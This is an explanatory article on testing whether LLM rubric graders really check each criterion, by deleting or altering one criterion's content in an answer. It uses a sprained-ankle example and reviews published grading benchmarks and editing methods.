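# Criterion-level ablation tests for checklist-style rubric graders

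## What does the test check, and why is agreement with experts not enough?

A checklist-style rubric grader is a language model that reads an answer to a question and decides whether it meets each item on a list of requirements. The list is the rubric, each item is a criterion, and each decision (met or not met) is a verdict. A criterion-level ablation test checks whether a verdict depends on the part of the answer it is about. The tester removes the content that meets one criterion, leaves the rest of the answer alone, and has the grader mark the edited answer. Only the verdict on that criterion should change.

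A simple program can't mark free-text answers against a key, and expert markers are slow and expensive. So developers use rubric graders to score benchmarks and, increasingly, to supply the reward when they train new models. To show that a grader works, they usually report how often its judgments match those of experts on the same answers. A grader that fails this check is useless, but one that passes may still be reaching its verdicts in the wrong way, and agreement figures are a poor way to detect that.

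### How a checklist grader works

HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries and released in 2025, is a widely used example. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used HealthBench to audit Google's AI-written search summaries, describes two of these criteria. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not work on viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

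The documentation page Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, from the UK government's collection of ready-made AI evaluations, works through a whole case. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin, and she is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. Four criteria add points: explaining why a doctor would prescribe insulin (5), giving safety monitoring instructions (7), addressing the fear of needles (6) and sending her to a professional about doses (4). Two criteria subtract points, one for inventing clinical information (−8) and one for being too technical (−2). The grader receives the conversation with the answer, one criterion, and an instruction to return its verdict in a fixed format. It then does the same for the next criterion. The score adds up the points of every criterion with the verdict "met" and divides by the total of the positive points:

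score = (sum of points over met criteria) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

The sample answer meets all four positive criteria and neither negative one, so it scores 22/22, or 1.0. It would have scored 16/22 (about 0.73) if it had ignored the needles, and 14/22 (about 0.64) if it had covered everything but also made something up. A single answer can score below zero, but the benchmark clips the final average to between 0 and 1.

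Agnoli and colleagues graded 3,474 search summaries against 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per question. They sent each criterion to the grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in a separate request, but every request contains the whole answer. When the grader checks whether the answer deals with needles, its input also includes a tidy, competent passage about blood sugar.

### The sprained ankle

A smaller case will serve from here on. An adult has twisted an ankle, it is swollen, and they ask how to treat it at home. The rubric has five criteria, worth one point each:

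- The answer tells the reader to elevate the ankle.
- It tells the reader to ice the ankle for 15 to 20 minutes through a cloth.
- It names at least two warning signs that need a doctor.
- It tells the reader to avoid heat for the first 48 hours.
- It uses plain language.

This answer meets all five:

> Rest the ankle and prop it up on a pillow whenever you sit or lie down. Wrap an ice pack in a thin towel and hold it on the swelling for 15 to 20 minutes, every two to three hours. Skip hot baths and heat packs for the first 48 hours. See a doctor straight away if your foot goes numb or the ankle has changed shape.

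The medical advice is standard. The NHS's *Sprains and strains* recommends raising the joint, icing it for up to 20 minutes at a time and avoiding heat for the first couple of days. It lists numbness and a changed shape among the reasons to go to hospital. *Sprains and strains* on nidirect, Northern Ireland's public information site, similarly recommends icing for 15 to 20 minutes, with the ice in a damp towel.

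To test the ice criterion, a tester deletes the sentence about ice and has the grader mark the shorter answer against the same five criteria. An edit like this, which removes or corrupts the content that meets one criterion and leaves the rest unchanged, is called an ablation. The ice criterion is the target criterion, and its verdict should change from met to not met because the answer no longer mentions ice. The other four are off-target criteria, and their verdicts should stay at met because the answer still meets them. If the ice verdict stays at met, the grader has given retained credit, which is credit for content that is gone. If an off-target verdict changes, such as the one on warning signs, that is spillover. The target flip rate is the share of valid ablations, over many answers and criteria, after which the target verdict changes from met to not met.

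The test has to check each verdict separately because the total score can be right when the verdicts are wrong. A correct grader lowers the ankle answer's score from 5 out of 5 to 4 out of 5, but so does a grader that wrongly keeps the point for ice and takes away the one for plain language.

### How a grader can agree with experts and check nothing

Suppose experts have judged 1,000 answers to the ankle question on the ice criterion. Half of the answers are good overall and half are poor, and the experts find that 90% of the good answers and 10% of the poor ones meet the criterion. A grader that responds only to an answer's overall quality would return "met" for every good answer and "not met" for every poor one, whatever the criterion is.

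| | Experts: met | Experts: not met | The grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 good answers | 450 | 50 | met, all 500 |
| 500 poor answers | 50 | 450 | not met, all 500 |

The grader matches the experts on 450 good answers and 450 poor ones, which is 90% agreement. Researchers often prefer Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance. The experts and the grader each return "met" half the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of answers. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.8. Agnoli and colleagues report kappas of 0.61 and 0.68 for two of their other automated measures and describe both as substantial agreement.

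The ablation removes the sentence about ice from each of the 450 good answers that mention it. The answers are still good without that sentence, so the grader still marks all 450 as met. The 50 poor answers that mention ice can't flip from met to not met, because the grader had already marked them not met. The target flip rate is therefore zero. If the experts judged the 450 edited answers, the grader would disagree with them on all 450.

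This grader is idealised. A real one that went by general impression would be less consistent on borderline answers, and removing a sentence would sometimes change its verdict. But the same arithmetic applies to figures other than 90%. If a share p of the good answers and 1 − p of the poor ones meet the criterion, the impression grader's agreement is p and its kappa is 2p − 1. Its agreement measures how closely the criterion tracks quality in that sample, and nothing about the grader. Psychologists have long known of the same weakness in human raters. They call it the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a work makes its separate ratings more alike.

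In the table, a grader that looks for ice and one that looks at quality return the same verdict on 900 of the 1,000 answers. They differ only on the other 100, which are good answers that leave out ice and poor answers that include it. Such answers are scarce in an ordinary sample, and an average over all 1,000 obscures them. An ablation produces them on demand by turning a good answer with ice into a good answer without it.

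Something close to this can happen with real data sets. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several graders with human labels on nine sets of answers, and on two of them it included baselines that never read the answer. One set contains long answers to questions from the forum Reddit, some written by Reddit users and some by ChatGPT. A baseline that used only the source of each answer matched the human rating 68.1% of the time, and no grader differed from it significantly. On a set of assistant replies, a baseline that returned a constant rating scored 60.0%, while the three language-model graders scored between 39.2% and 54.6%. Both sets use graded levels rather than met or not met, so they are similar to the checklist case but not the same. Still, the Reddit result closely resembles the impression grader, because a rough proxy for the kind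 of answer did about as well as reading it.

The wording of a criterion can also help predict the grader's verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a small grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge answers from four models against HealthBench criteria. They trained a text classifier to predict those verdicts without seeing the answer or the conversation, only the criterion. On criteria not used in training, its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "met" cases and the accuracy on "not met" cases, so guessing scores 0.5.

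Much of this can be explained by the criteria themselves. Some are hard, weak models almost never meet them, and the wording shows which ones they are. So the result does not prove that the grader ignored the answers, but it does suggest that a fairly good match with a set of verdicts can be easy to achieve.

### What the agreement studies find

HealthBench includes a check against physicians. Its comparison set holds 29,511 judgements of whether an answer meets a criterion, each with verdicts from two to five physicians. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for "met" verdicts and another for "not met" verdicts, then averages the two. Agnoli and colleagues reran the check on a random 3,000 of these cases. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a similar result for an open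 model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 where the physicians scored 0.672. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three inexpensive 2026 graders with the physicians' majority verdict on a HealthBench sample and found accuracies from 70.4% to 79.6%.

These graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but the physicians' verdicts cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. In the sample that Agnoli and colleagues graded, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were each specific to one conversation, so their grades were not checked against physicians' verdicts.

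The gap may matter in practice. Gemma-4-31B scored OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher than OpenAI did on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the hard subset, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. OpenAI's figures come from its model card, so the two graders probably did not grade the same answers. *MeditronFO* still attributes the difference to leniency on the conversation-specific criteria, and rules out comparing its scores with published ones.

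A grader can also reach the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) looked at medical chatbot answers that both a model and a clinician had called incomplete. All of these model–clinician pairs would count as successes in an agreement table, but only 24.6% named the same core omission, and 30.2% named entirely different ones. Judging the completeness of a whole answer does leave more room to differ than judging a single criterion about ice.

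Consistency between runs is not enough either. *Rubricon* (2026) compared four graders with experts on more than 3,400 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and chose GPT-5 mini, whose verdicts over eight repeated runs agreed on 97.2% of criteria. Low rerun noise (the rate at which verdicts change when the same grader marks the same unedited answer again) is useful, but it doesn't rule out an impression grader, since the one in the table has no rerun noise.

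Two benchmarks from 2026 measure accuracy separately for each criterion, which is the right level of detail for this question. Neither is an ablation test, because both use the models' answers unedited.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a model's answer and one criterion that people had written or checked. Most of the labels come from other models. Four language models first judged whole checklists, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then judged the disputed criteria individually, and the cases on which they now agreed form an easy set of 2,034. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments about the remaining cases. Pan and colleagues kept the cases on which these two agreed as a hard set of 1,452 and discarded the others.

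GPT-4o, which earlier benchmarks often used as a grader, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard set. The highest score on that set was 84.8%, from o3, which had been used to help write the labels. Scores at that level are hard to interpret because two people who checked a sample of 160 labels agreed with 85.0% of them.

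RuVerBench, introduced in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), has more reliable labels. Two groups of people independently labeled all 2,458 cases. The groups agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81), and the team settled the rest by going back to the evidence. Of these cases, 1,615 are on research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and 843 are on the logs of coding agents, which average 49,400.

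Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on the reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding logs, with 89.4%. Against the final labels, the human labellers scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the logs. The best models were about as accurate as people on this measure, which is evidence against the claim that language models cannot judge single criteria.

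Peng and colleagues read through the strongest models' remaining errors and found two main types. In one, the grader adds a demand that the criterion does not make. In the other, which they call partial satisfaction, it treats part of the evidence as if it were all of it. They illustrate the benchmark with a coding assistant whose hidden instructions tell it never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant correctly refuses but mentions the rule. The criterion covers only whether the assistant kept its instructions out of its messages. The grader wrongly marked it "met" because the assistant had revealed no secrets, which was a related but separate requirement.

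An ablation test is designed to detect errors like that one. A benchmark of unedited answers cannot show how common they would be if the decisive content were removed, because it has no second copy of each answer that differs only in that content. A balanced accuracy of 94.7% also does not show how much of that accuracy a grader could have achieved by judging overall quality.

Pan and colleagues avoided artificial failures on purpose, because a grader's behaviour on doctored answers may not carry over to the failures that models produce. That is a fair objection to ablation tests in general, and a reason to run both kinds of study. But real failures tend to occur together. An answer that leaves out the ice has often left out something else as well, and a grader can then correctly mark the ice criterion as failed because of the other omission.

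### Blank pages and model answers

Another common safeguard is to give the grader answers whose correct score is not in dispute. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, did this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six inexpensive grader configurations each marked eight answer sheets three times. Models had written six of the sheets. The other two, an empty sheet and a reference sheet with the official answers, were anchors. The empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings. On the 16 questions that have an official answer, the reference sheet averaged 0.990 of full marks and got at least 0.9 in 285 of 288 gradings. No human marker took part, so the anchors are the only ground truth in the study.

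Comparing the two sheets does rule out a grader that never reads the answer, since it would give both the same mark, and these graders clearly did not. But the sheets differ in everything at once. On the ankle question, the blank page deserves 0 out of 5 and the four-sentence model answer deserves 5 out of 5. The impression grader gets both exactly right because they are the worst and best possible answers. An answer with four of the five things present separates the graders, because the total has to fall on account of the one that is missing.

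Lin also deleted the criteria and their levels from the marking scheme for twelve of the questions, left the official answer in, and had the same graders mark every sheet again. Lin calls this an ablation too, but it removes part of the rubric rather than part of the answer. Reliability, here the share of score variance that reflects differences between answers rather than between graders, barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. The graders could evidently produce much the same totals by comparing each answer with the official one. That may be a good way to mark an exam, but it means that sensible, stable totals are not evidence that the graders checked the criteria one by one.

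### Where the test comes from

The idea is older than rubric graders. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued that accuracy on held-out data often overestimates how well language models perform. They borrowed a method from software testing, in which the tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output responds as it should. Their tool, CheckList, is unrelated to grading checklists. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline. Its directional tests make a change that should move the output in a known direction. When the researchers added phrases like "You are lame" to such tweets, one commercial system rated the result as more positive 34.6% of the time. An ablation test is a directional test on the target criterion and an invariance test on all the others.

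Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to existing test items that usually changed the correct label, and counted a model as consistent only if it got every version right. Performance fell by up to 25% on some data sets. They argued that ordinary test sets have systematic gaps, so a model can do well by following a simple rule instead of using the skill being tested, much as a grader can go by overall quality instead of checking for the ice. They also warned that such a test has only negative predictive power, a limit that applies to every result in this field. A failure shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong, but a pass cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can write out all the edits that might have exposed an error.

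## How is one criterion's content removed without disturbing the rest?

Deleting the sentence about ice from the ankle answer disturbs nothing else, because the answer has only four sentences and each makes a separate point. Most answers are harder to edit because they repeat themselves, end with a summary and fit two pieces of advice into one sentence. If a careless edit leaves some of the required content in place, a grader that correctly keeps its verdict at met appears to be giving retained credit. If the edit also removes content that another criterion requires, a correct change in that criterion's verdict looks like spillover.

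### The procedure

The steps below combine practices that published studies mostly use separately.

1. Choose an answer and a criterion that experts agree the answer meets. If they disagree, nobody can say what the verdict should have been before the edit, let alone after it.
2. Mark every passage that helps to meet the criterion, including repeats, examples and closing summaries.
3. Edit the marked passages and leave everything else alone.
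4. Repair what the edit has broken, such as grammar, list numbering, or a "this" that pointed to the missing text.
5. Ask someone who has not seen the grader's verdicts to judge the edited answer on every criterion. The edit is valid if the answer now fails the target criterion and its standing on all the others is unchanged.

When marking text for deletion, a tester can easily miss a place where the answer repeats the same content. Suppose the ankle answer ended with "So: rest, ice, and keep it raised." Deleting "prop it up on a pillow" from the first sentence would remove the detailed instruction, but the answer would still meet the elevation criterion because of its last line. Whether leftover text matters depends on how much the criterion requires. The same last line would not meet the ice criterion, because it gives neither the time nor the cloth.

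Research on how models explain their own decisions offers a precedent for marking passages before editing them. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) compares two ways of getting a model to revise a scenario so that its own answer would change. The first is to ask for the revision directly. The second is to have the model select the passages that decided its answer, then let it change only those. This restriction is useful in an ablation test because anyone can compare the two versions word by word to check whether the edit changed anything outside the marked passages.

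The checker in step 5 should not see the grader's verdicts, because a person who knows that the grader kept a verdict at "met" may look for a phrase that excuses it. Mixing some unedited answers into the batch also helps, because the checker then can't assume that something is missing. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written financial research reports, used this kind of blind labelling on unedited reports. Its first author, a finance graduate student, judged 300 requirements from blank forms without seeing either of the two graders' verdicts. The labels were not independent, however, because the first author had also helped to design the benchmark.

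### What each kind of edit can show

Deletion is only one way to make an answer fail a criterion. The table shows five edits for the ice criterion, which requires applying ice through a cloth for 15 to 20 minutes.

| Edit | The ice advice afterwards | What it suggests if the verdict stays at met |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | The grader gives credit with no supporting text |
| Vaguer statement | "Put something cold on the swelling now and then." | The grader gives credit for the topic |
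| Wrong value | "Wrap an ice pack in a thin towel and hold it on the swelling for 45 to 60 minutes, every two to three hours." | The grader does not check the number |
| Negation | "There is no point in holding an ice pack on the swelling, even for 15 to 20 minutes through a thin towel." | The grader matches keywords |
| Removal of one part | "Hold an ice pack on the swelling for 15 to 20 minutes, every two to three hours." | The grader gives full credit for part of the content |

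Deleting the content leaves the least room for dispute about whether the response still meets the criterion. It is also the easiest test for a grader to pass, because a program that only searched for a keyword, such as "ice" for a criterion about ice, would pass it.

Replacing a statement with a vaguer one is harder, and whether the edit is valid depends on the criterion's wording. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical assistants, tells its rubric-writing model to require that the answer "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" (creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function) rather than "mentions the creatinine value". An answer with the wrong number arguably still meets the looser criterion, so a tester could not test that criterion by substituting a wrong value.

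Changing a value alters two numbers in the ankle answer but keeps its length and structure, so an impression grader has very little to react to. The new value has to be clearly wrong, such as 45 to 60 minutes, because 25 minutes would be debatable. The drawback is that the answer now contains an error, which can rightly change other verdicts if the rubric has a criterion about accuracy.

Negating a criterion's content reverses the advice but keeps most of the original words, so a grader that matches keywords may still give credit. Some grader prompts guard against this. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) includes a German prompt for marking students' answers, under which rhetorical questions, negated statements and rejected content do not count as mentions. A prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) instructs the grader to go by meaning and evidence, not keywords. If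 a grader still marks the criterion as met after negation, that is strong evidence that it is not checking the meaning. A changed verdict is weaker evidence that it is, because telling someone not to ice a sprain is bad advice, and a grader may mark the answer down for that without having checked the criterion.

Removing one part works well for compound criteria. Cutting the towel leaves two of the three things the ice criterion requires. Cutting "or the ankle has changed shape" from the last sentence leaves one warning sign where the rubric requires at least two, and the prompts in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* state that such quantifiers are binding. These edits directly test for the partial-satisfaction errors that Peng and colleagues found in the strongest graders. A tester needs a separate edit for each part, since a grader might check the time and ignore the towel.

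The expected result of that edit also depends on the scale. If the only verdicts are met and not met, the verdict has to change. The grading prompt for the ResearchRubrics benchmark, reprinted in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), allows half credit, and one prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) asks for a score from 0 to 10. On those scales, the ankle answer without the towel should lose some credit but not all of it.

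A tester learns more from several edits to the same criterion's content than from any one of them. If deleting the instruction flips the verdict but replacing it with a vaguer statement does not, the grader is checking for the topic of icing and not for the instruction.

### Two published editing methods

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, edit answers to decide whether a proposed criterion deserves a place in a rubric. A language model writes an answer, a⁺, that meets the proposed criterion and all the existing ones. The model then turns it into a⁻ with "the smallest edit that makes the target FAIL", keeping every other criterion satisfied. A verifier, which is also a language model, marks both answers, and the pair survives only if the verdicts come out like this:

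| | a⁺ | a⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed criterion | met | not met |
| Every existing criterion | met | met |

With the five ankle criteria, the verifier would have to return nine "met" verdicts and one "not met" verdict. If an attempt fails, the editing model gets feedback and tries again.

This is step 5 of the procedure with a model as the checker. It works for judging criteria, but a test of a grader needs a checker other than that grader. Otherwise, every edited response that still got credit for the removed criterion would fail the check, the tester would discard it as a bad edit, and the target flip rate would be 100% for any grader.

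Yang and colleagues also found that their edits often remove everything connected with the target criterion, which damages the answer. In their example, the question is which of four numbers is prime, and the only existing criterion is that the answer selects 29. The target criterion, a proposed addition, requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. The edited answer loses all of its reasoning and reads "Answer: (C)." It passes the check because the existing criterion doesn't require a justification. Merging the two steps into one would have violated the target criterion and kept the reasoning. Because the check covers only what the rubric lists, it can miss other damage that an impression grader can respond to.

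Their remedy is a second pair, built in the opposite order. The model writes the best answer it can that violates the proposed criterion (b⁻), then makes a minimal edit so that it meets the criterion (b⁺). In the ankle example, that means writing good advice that never relied on ice, then adding the ice. Nothing has been cut from the shorter answer, so it has no damage that would show a grader something is missing. A careful tester would run both directions and expect the verdict to depend on whether the answer includes ice each time.

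Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, built "near-miss pairs" to compare ways of generating rubrics. GPT-4.1 takes a reference answer to a health question, makes exactly one clinically meaningful change and leaves the rest as it was. It might omit a warning sign, change how urgently the patient should seek care, remove a contraindication (a reason not to use a treatment) or add unsupported reassurance. A good rubric should help a judge score the original higher.

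These edits are realistic and medically serious, but the editor chooses a fact to change without first choosing a criterion to violate. Suppose the ankle answer said to see a doctor "within a few weeks" instead of "straight away" if the foot goes numb or the ankle has changed shape. This advice is dangerous, but the answer still names two signs that need a doctor, and none of the five criteria covers how soon to see one, so a correct grader gives both versions 5 out of 5. With the best rubrics that Chen and colleagues tested, the judge tied 61.8% of the pairs. Some of those ties may be grading errors, and others may occur because the rubric doesn't cover the changed fact. In an ablation test, the editor avoids this ambiguity by choosing the criterion first.

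### Criteria that a simple deletion cannot test

Two criteria may depend on the same sentence. If the ankle answer had said "Lie down with the ankle on a pillow and hold an ice pack, wrapped in a thin towel, on the swelling for 15 to 20 minutes", deleting the sentence would make the answer fail both the elevation and ice criteria. To remove only the ice content, the tester can delete the phrase about the ice pack and leave "Lie down with the ankle on a pillow."

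One criterion's content can't always be removed on its own when criteria overlap. Chen and colleagues print an example rubric for a question from a 74-year-old with mild heart trouble who asks how many years they have left. It gives 10 points for avoiding a specific prediction and encouraging the person to see a professional, and takes away 5 for failing to encourage a consultation. Removing that encouragement should change the first verdict to not met and the penalty to met, lowering the score by 15 points. The tester should either leave out such criteria or write down both expected changes in advance. When Wang and colleagues deleted whole blocks of text from reports, they counted the questions that shared a deleted block separately from those that did not.

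Plain language is a property of the whole answer, so there is no passage to delete. One option is to rewrite everything:

> The joint should stay still, and be raised on a pillow when you are sitting or lying down. An ice pack wrapped in cloth should go on for 15 to 20 minutes every two to three hours. You should not apply heat for the first 48 hours. Loss of feeling further down the limb or a visible deformity needs urgent medical attention.

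The advice is the same and the other four criteria still hold, but the edit changed every sentence. If the grader's verdict on warning signs now changes, the cause may be the phrase "distal sensory loss", and the tester will struggle to tell whether the change is spillover or a fair objection to the phrase.

The alternative is to leave the answer unchanged and reverse the criterion. Bagaria and colleagues did this for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using a small model, Mistral-7B, to write the reversed criteria and checking the pairs by hand. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of pairs with answers from LLaMA. These rates are very low, although 100% may not be the right target. An answer of middling difficulty can fail both "uses plain language" and "uses highly technical language", so its verdict should stay the same. Reversal also tests whether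 the grader uses the criterion, not whether it uses the answer.

Deletion also doesn't work for most criteria that penalise bad content. For example, a blank page and a good answer both avoid HealthBench's warfarin penalty. *Rubricon* includes a prompt for finding such criteria and suggesting positive replacements. "Does not fabricate data", for instance, becomes a requirement to use the specific values given in the question, and a tester can then delete those values from the answer. The prompt exempts necessary safety criteria, and *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* requires such a criterion for every safety-critical decision.

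To test a criterion that penalizes an error, the tester has to insert the error or remove it from an answer that already contains it. Suppose the ankle rubric had a sixth criterion that subtracts points for recommending more than the stated dose of a painkiller. The tester could add "For the pain, take twice as many paracetamol tablets as the packet allows." The error should not affect any other criterion. For a general penalty on bad advice, adding "a hot bath tonight will help" would be a poor test because it would also violate the criterion about heat.

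The tester also has to know which way the verdict should move. The prompts in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* have the grader score undesirable behaviour as written, so "met" means the flaw is present. In the prompts from *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, a criterion that tells the answer to avoid something passes only if that thing is absent. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, removed the confusion by having a model restate every flaw as its opposite, so that recommending an unsafe treatment became not recommending one. "Met" is then always good, so the verdict should always move from met to not met, although testing a restated flaw still requires inserting the error.

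### Does implied content count?

A tester might replace the sentence about heat with "From the third day on, a warm bath can ease the stiffness." The answer would no longer tell the reader to avoid heat for the first 48 hours, but many readers would still infer it, so it is unclear whether the criterion's content has been removed.

Several published prompts require a strict reading, in which a claim counts only if the answer states it. The ResearchRubrics prompt in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* limits the grader to what is explicitly present and forbids assumptions about implied or missing content. The German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* does the same and tells the grader to mark doubtful cases as not met. Wang and colleagues bar their graders from filling gaps with their own knowledge of the field. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade open-ended legal answers,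 proposes tying each point to checkable content and using ordinary code to verify the grader's quotations. A quotation that fails the check is treated as a system error, and the student is not penalized for it.

Strictness is especially appealing when the grader is a language model. Because ice is part of the standard treatment for sprains, a model could treat almost any sensible answer about an ankle as implying it, even though the person with the swollen ankle may not be able to make that inference. The ice criterion would then no longer separate one answer from another.

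The lenient reader accepts whatever a competent reader would infer. People write for readers who can draw conclusions, and a rule that ignores this penalises concise answers, rewards ones that spell out the obvious, and can mark down a correct answer for its phrasing. Even the German prompt allows synonyms, customary abbreviations and obvious typing errors. Grading the ankle answer requires some of that tolerance, since it never uses the word "elevate".

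Experts also disagree about this. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right conclusion and gave the substance of the relevant provision, but did not name its section number. Three human examiners gave it 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0, and the marking regulation does not settle who was right. Three language-model judges gave scores in between, closer to the two lenient examiners. All three models named the missing section in their justifications and lowered the mark for its absence, but the case shows how easily a model can fill in what an answer leaves out.

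Which edits are valid depends on whether content that a competent reader could still infer counts as removed, and this choice can change a grader's result a good deal. In an invented set of 100 edits, the content is gone on either reading in 70, a competent reader could still infer it in 20, and the edit failed in 10, leaving the content plainly there. A lenient grader changes its verdict only on the 70. That is 70 of 70 valid edits if inferable content counts as present, and 70 of 90 if it counts as removed.

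| Reading used by the checker | Valid edits | Verdicts that flip | Target flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Lenient | 70 | 70 | 100% |

The grader did the same thing in both rows. A strict grader that changed its verdict on all 90 would score 100% in either row, even though it would have wrongly refused credit 20 times on the lenient reading.

The tester should choose the rule before making any edits and give it to both the checker and the grader. Otherwise the test may show only that the two followed different rules. A strict rule that allows synonyms is the better default, because the test is meant to show whether a verdict depends on the text, and allowing generous inference makes that hard to tell. The 20 disputed edits are worth keeping as a separate group, since they show which rule the grader follows in practice.

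### Who should make the edits?

Experts are the safest choice for editing medical or legal content. They can see that "no feeling in the toes" repeats the warning about numbness, and they can tell whether a changed dose is wrong or only unusual. But they are slow and expensive, and different experts will cut different amounts. An expert who expects the grader to fail may make edits that are subtler than necessary.

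A script removes exactly the marked words, and does so the same way every time. But it relies entirely on the marks and can't repair a sentence. If the sentence after a deletion begins "Then take it off", the script leaves that sentence in place even when "it" no longer refers to anything, and the grader may respond to the broken reference. Scripts are best for deleting self-contained sentences and swapping numbers.

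Language models write fluent edits cheaply, so Yang et al., Chen et al. and Skalnes et al. all use them. But the models can also cut too much, as in the prime-number example, or polish sentences they should have left alone. Skalnes et al. told their editing model to change as little as possible, but it still changed about 60 words on average when removing the content for a single criterion.

Using the same model to edit and grade adds another risk. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 made the edits and was also the main judge. If a model misses a paraphrase of the required content when it edits, it may miss it again when it grades. The verdict then flips even though the answer still meets the criterion, and the test wrongly records a success. Skalnes and colleagues instead had the model that wrote each answer edit it, which should keep the style consistent, and used a different model,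 Gemini 3.8 Flash, to grade the result.

The editor should see the rest of the rubric, because a test of a grader needs the edit to leave the other criteria unaffected. Yang and colleagues show the editor the other criteria and tell it to keep them satisfied. Skalnes and colleagues hid the other criteria when they edited for one at a time, because they wanted to see which of them would change too. An editor that sees the other criteria may add text to keep them satisfied, such as an extra line about heat, but the word-by-word comparison will catch that.

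For a few hundred edits, it is reasonable to have an expert mark the passages, a model edit only those passages, a script reject any change outside them, and a second person check the final result.

### Control edits

Verdicts sometimes change because the text was edited, regardless of what the edit removed. To account for this, the tester also makes control edits, which alter a similar amount of text but remove nothing that any criterion needs. If the verdict on the ice criterion flips as often after control edits as after ablations, the ablation flips are not evidence that the grader was checking for ice.

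*Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effect of a targeted change to a model's prompt with that of a paraphrase that alters the same percentage of tokens. It studies prompt changes in general, not grading. The percentages have to match because models react more when more of the text changes. On MedPerturb, a data set of deliberately altered medical cases, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant against that baseline. The method still detected gender bias in a data set of biographies, so it does not erase every effect.

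Matching the size is awkward for the ankle answer. The sentence about ice has 24 of its 67 words, or 36%, and the answer has no padding of that length to cut. The solution is to add some before the test starts. The tester puts this sentence, also 24 words long, next to the one about ice:

> Sprains like this are common, and most people's ankles feel much better within about two weeks of the injury.

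The starting answer now has 91 words. Deleting the sentence about ice produces the ablation, and deleting the new sentence produces the control. Both leave four sentences and 67 words, and both cuts fall in the same part of the answer. Across answers, the tester should put the extra sentence before the target half the time and after it otherwise, in case the grader gives more weight to one position. The blind checker should also judge the control edits and confirm that the answer still meets every criterion.

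When an edit replaces text, the control should replace text in the same way. For the wrong value, the tester can change "every two to three hours" to "every three to four hours". This alters two numbers in the same sentence, and the ice criterion doesn't cover how often to apply the ice. For the vaguer statement, the tester can paraphrase the original instruction, keeping the ice, the time and the cloth. For the dangerous painkiller advice, the tester can put "For the pain, take only as many paracetamol tablets as the packet allows" in the same place. If the penalty applies to that sentence as well, the grader is reacting to any mention of painkillers.

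Controls can also add text. Wang and colleagues padded reports with 40% irrelevant text, or with duplicated paragraphs, to test whether length alone would raise the scores, and found no detectable increase. They did not try on-topic padding with no substance, which is a harder test for a grader that gives credit for the topic. In the ankle answer, such padding might be a sentence after the deletion saying that people have long used cold to treat sprains. It mentions the right subject in about the right place but gives no instruction.

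## How are the changes in verdicts scored?

Suppose a tester has 40 answers to the ankle question. Each answer meets all five criteria, and the grader has marked all five as met. The tester makes five edited copies of each answer, one for each criterion, which gives 200 ablations. The grader then marks every edited answer on the whole rubric and returns 1,000 verdicts. Of these, 200 should change and 800 should stay the same, so a single error rate would be hard to interpret.

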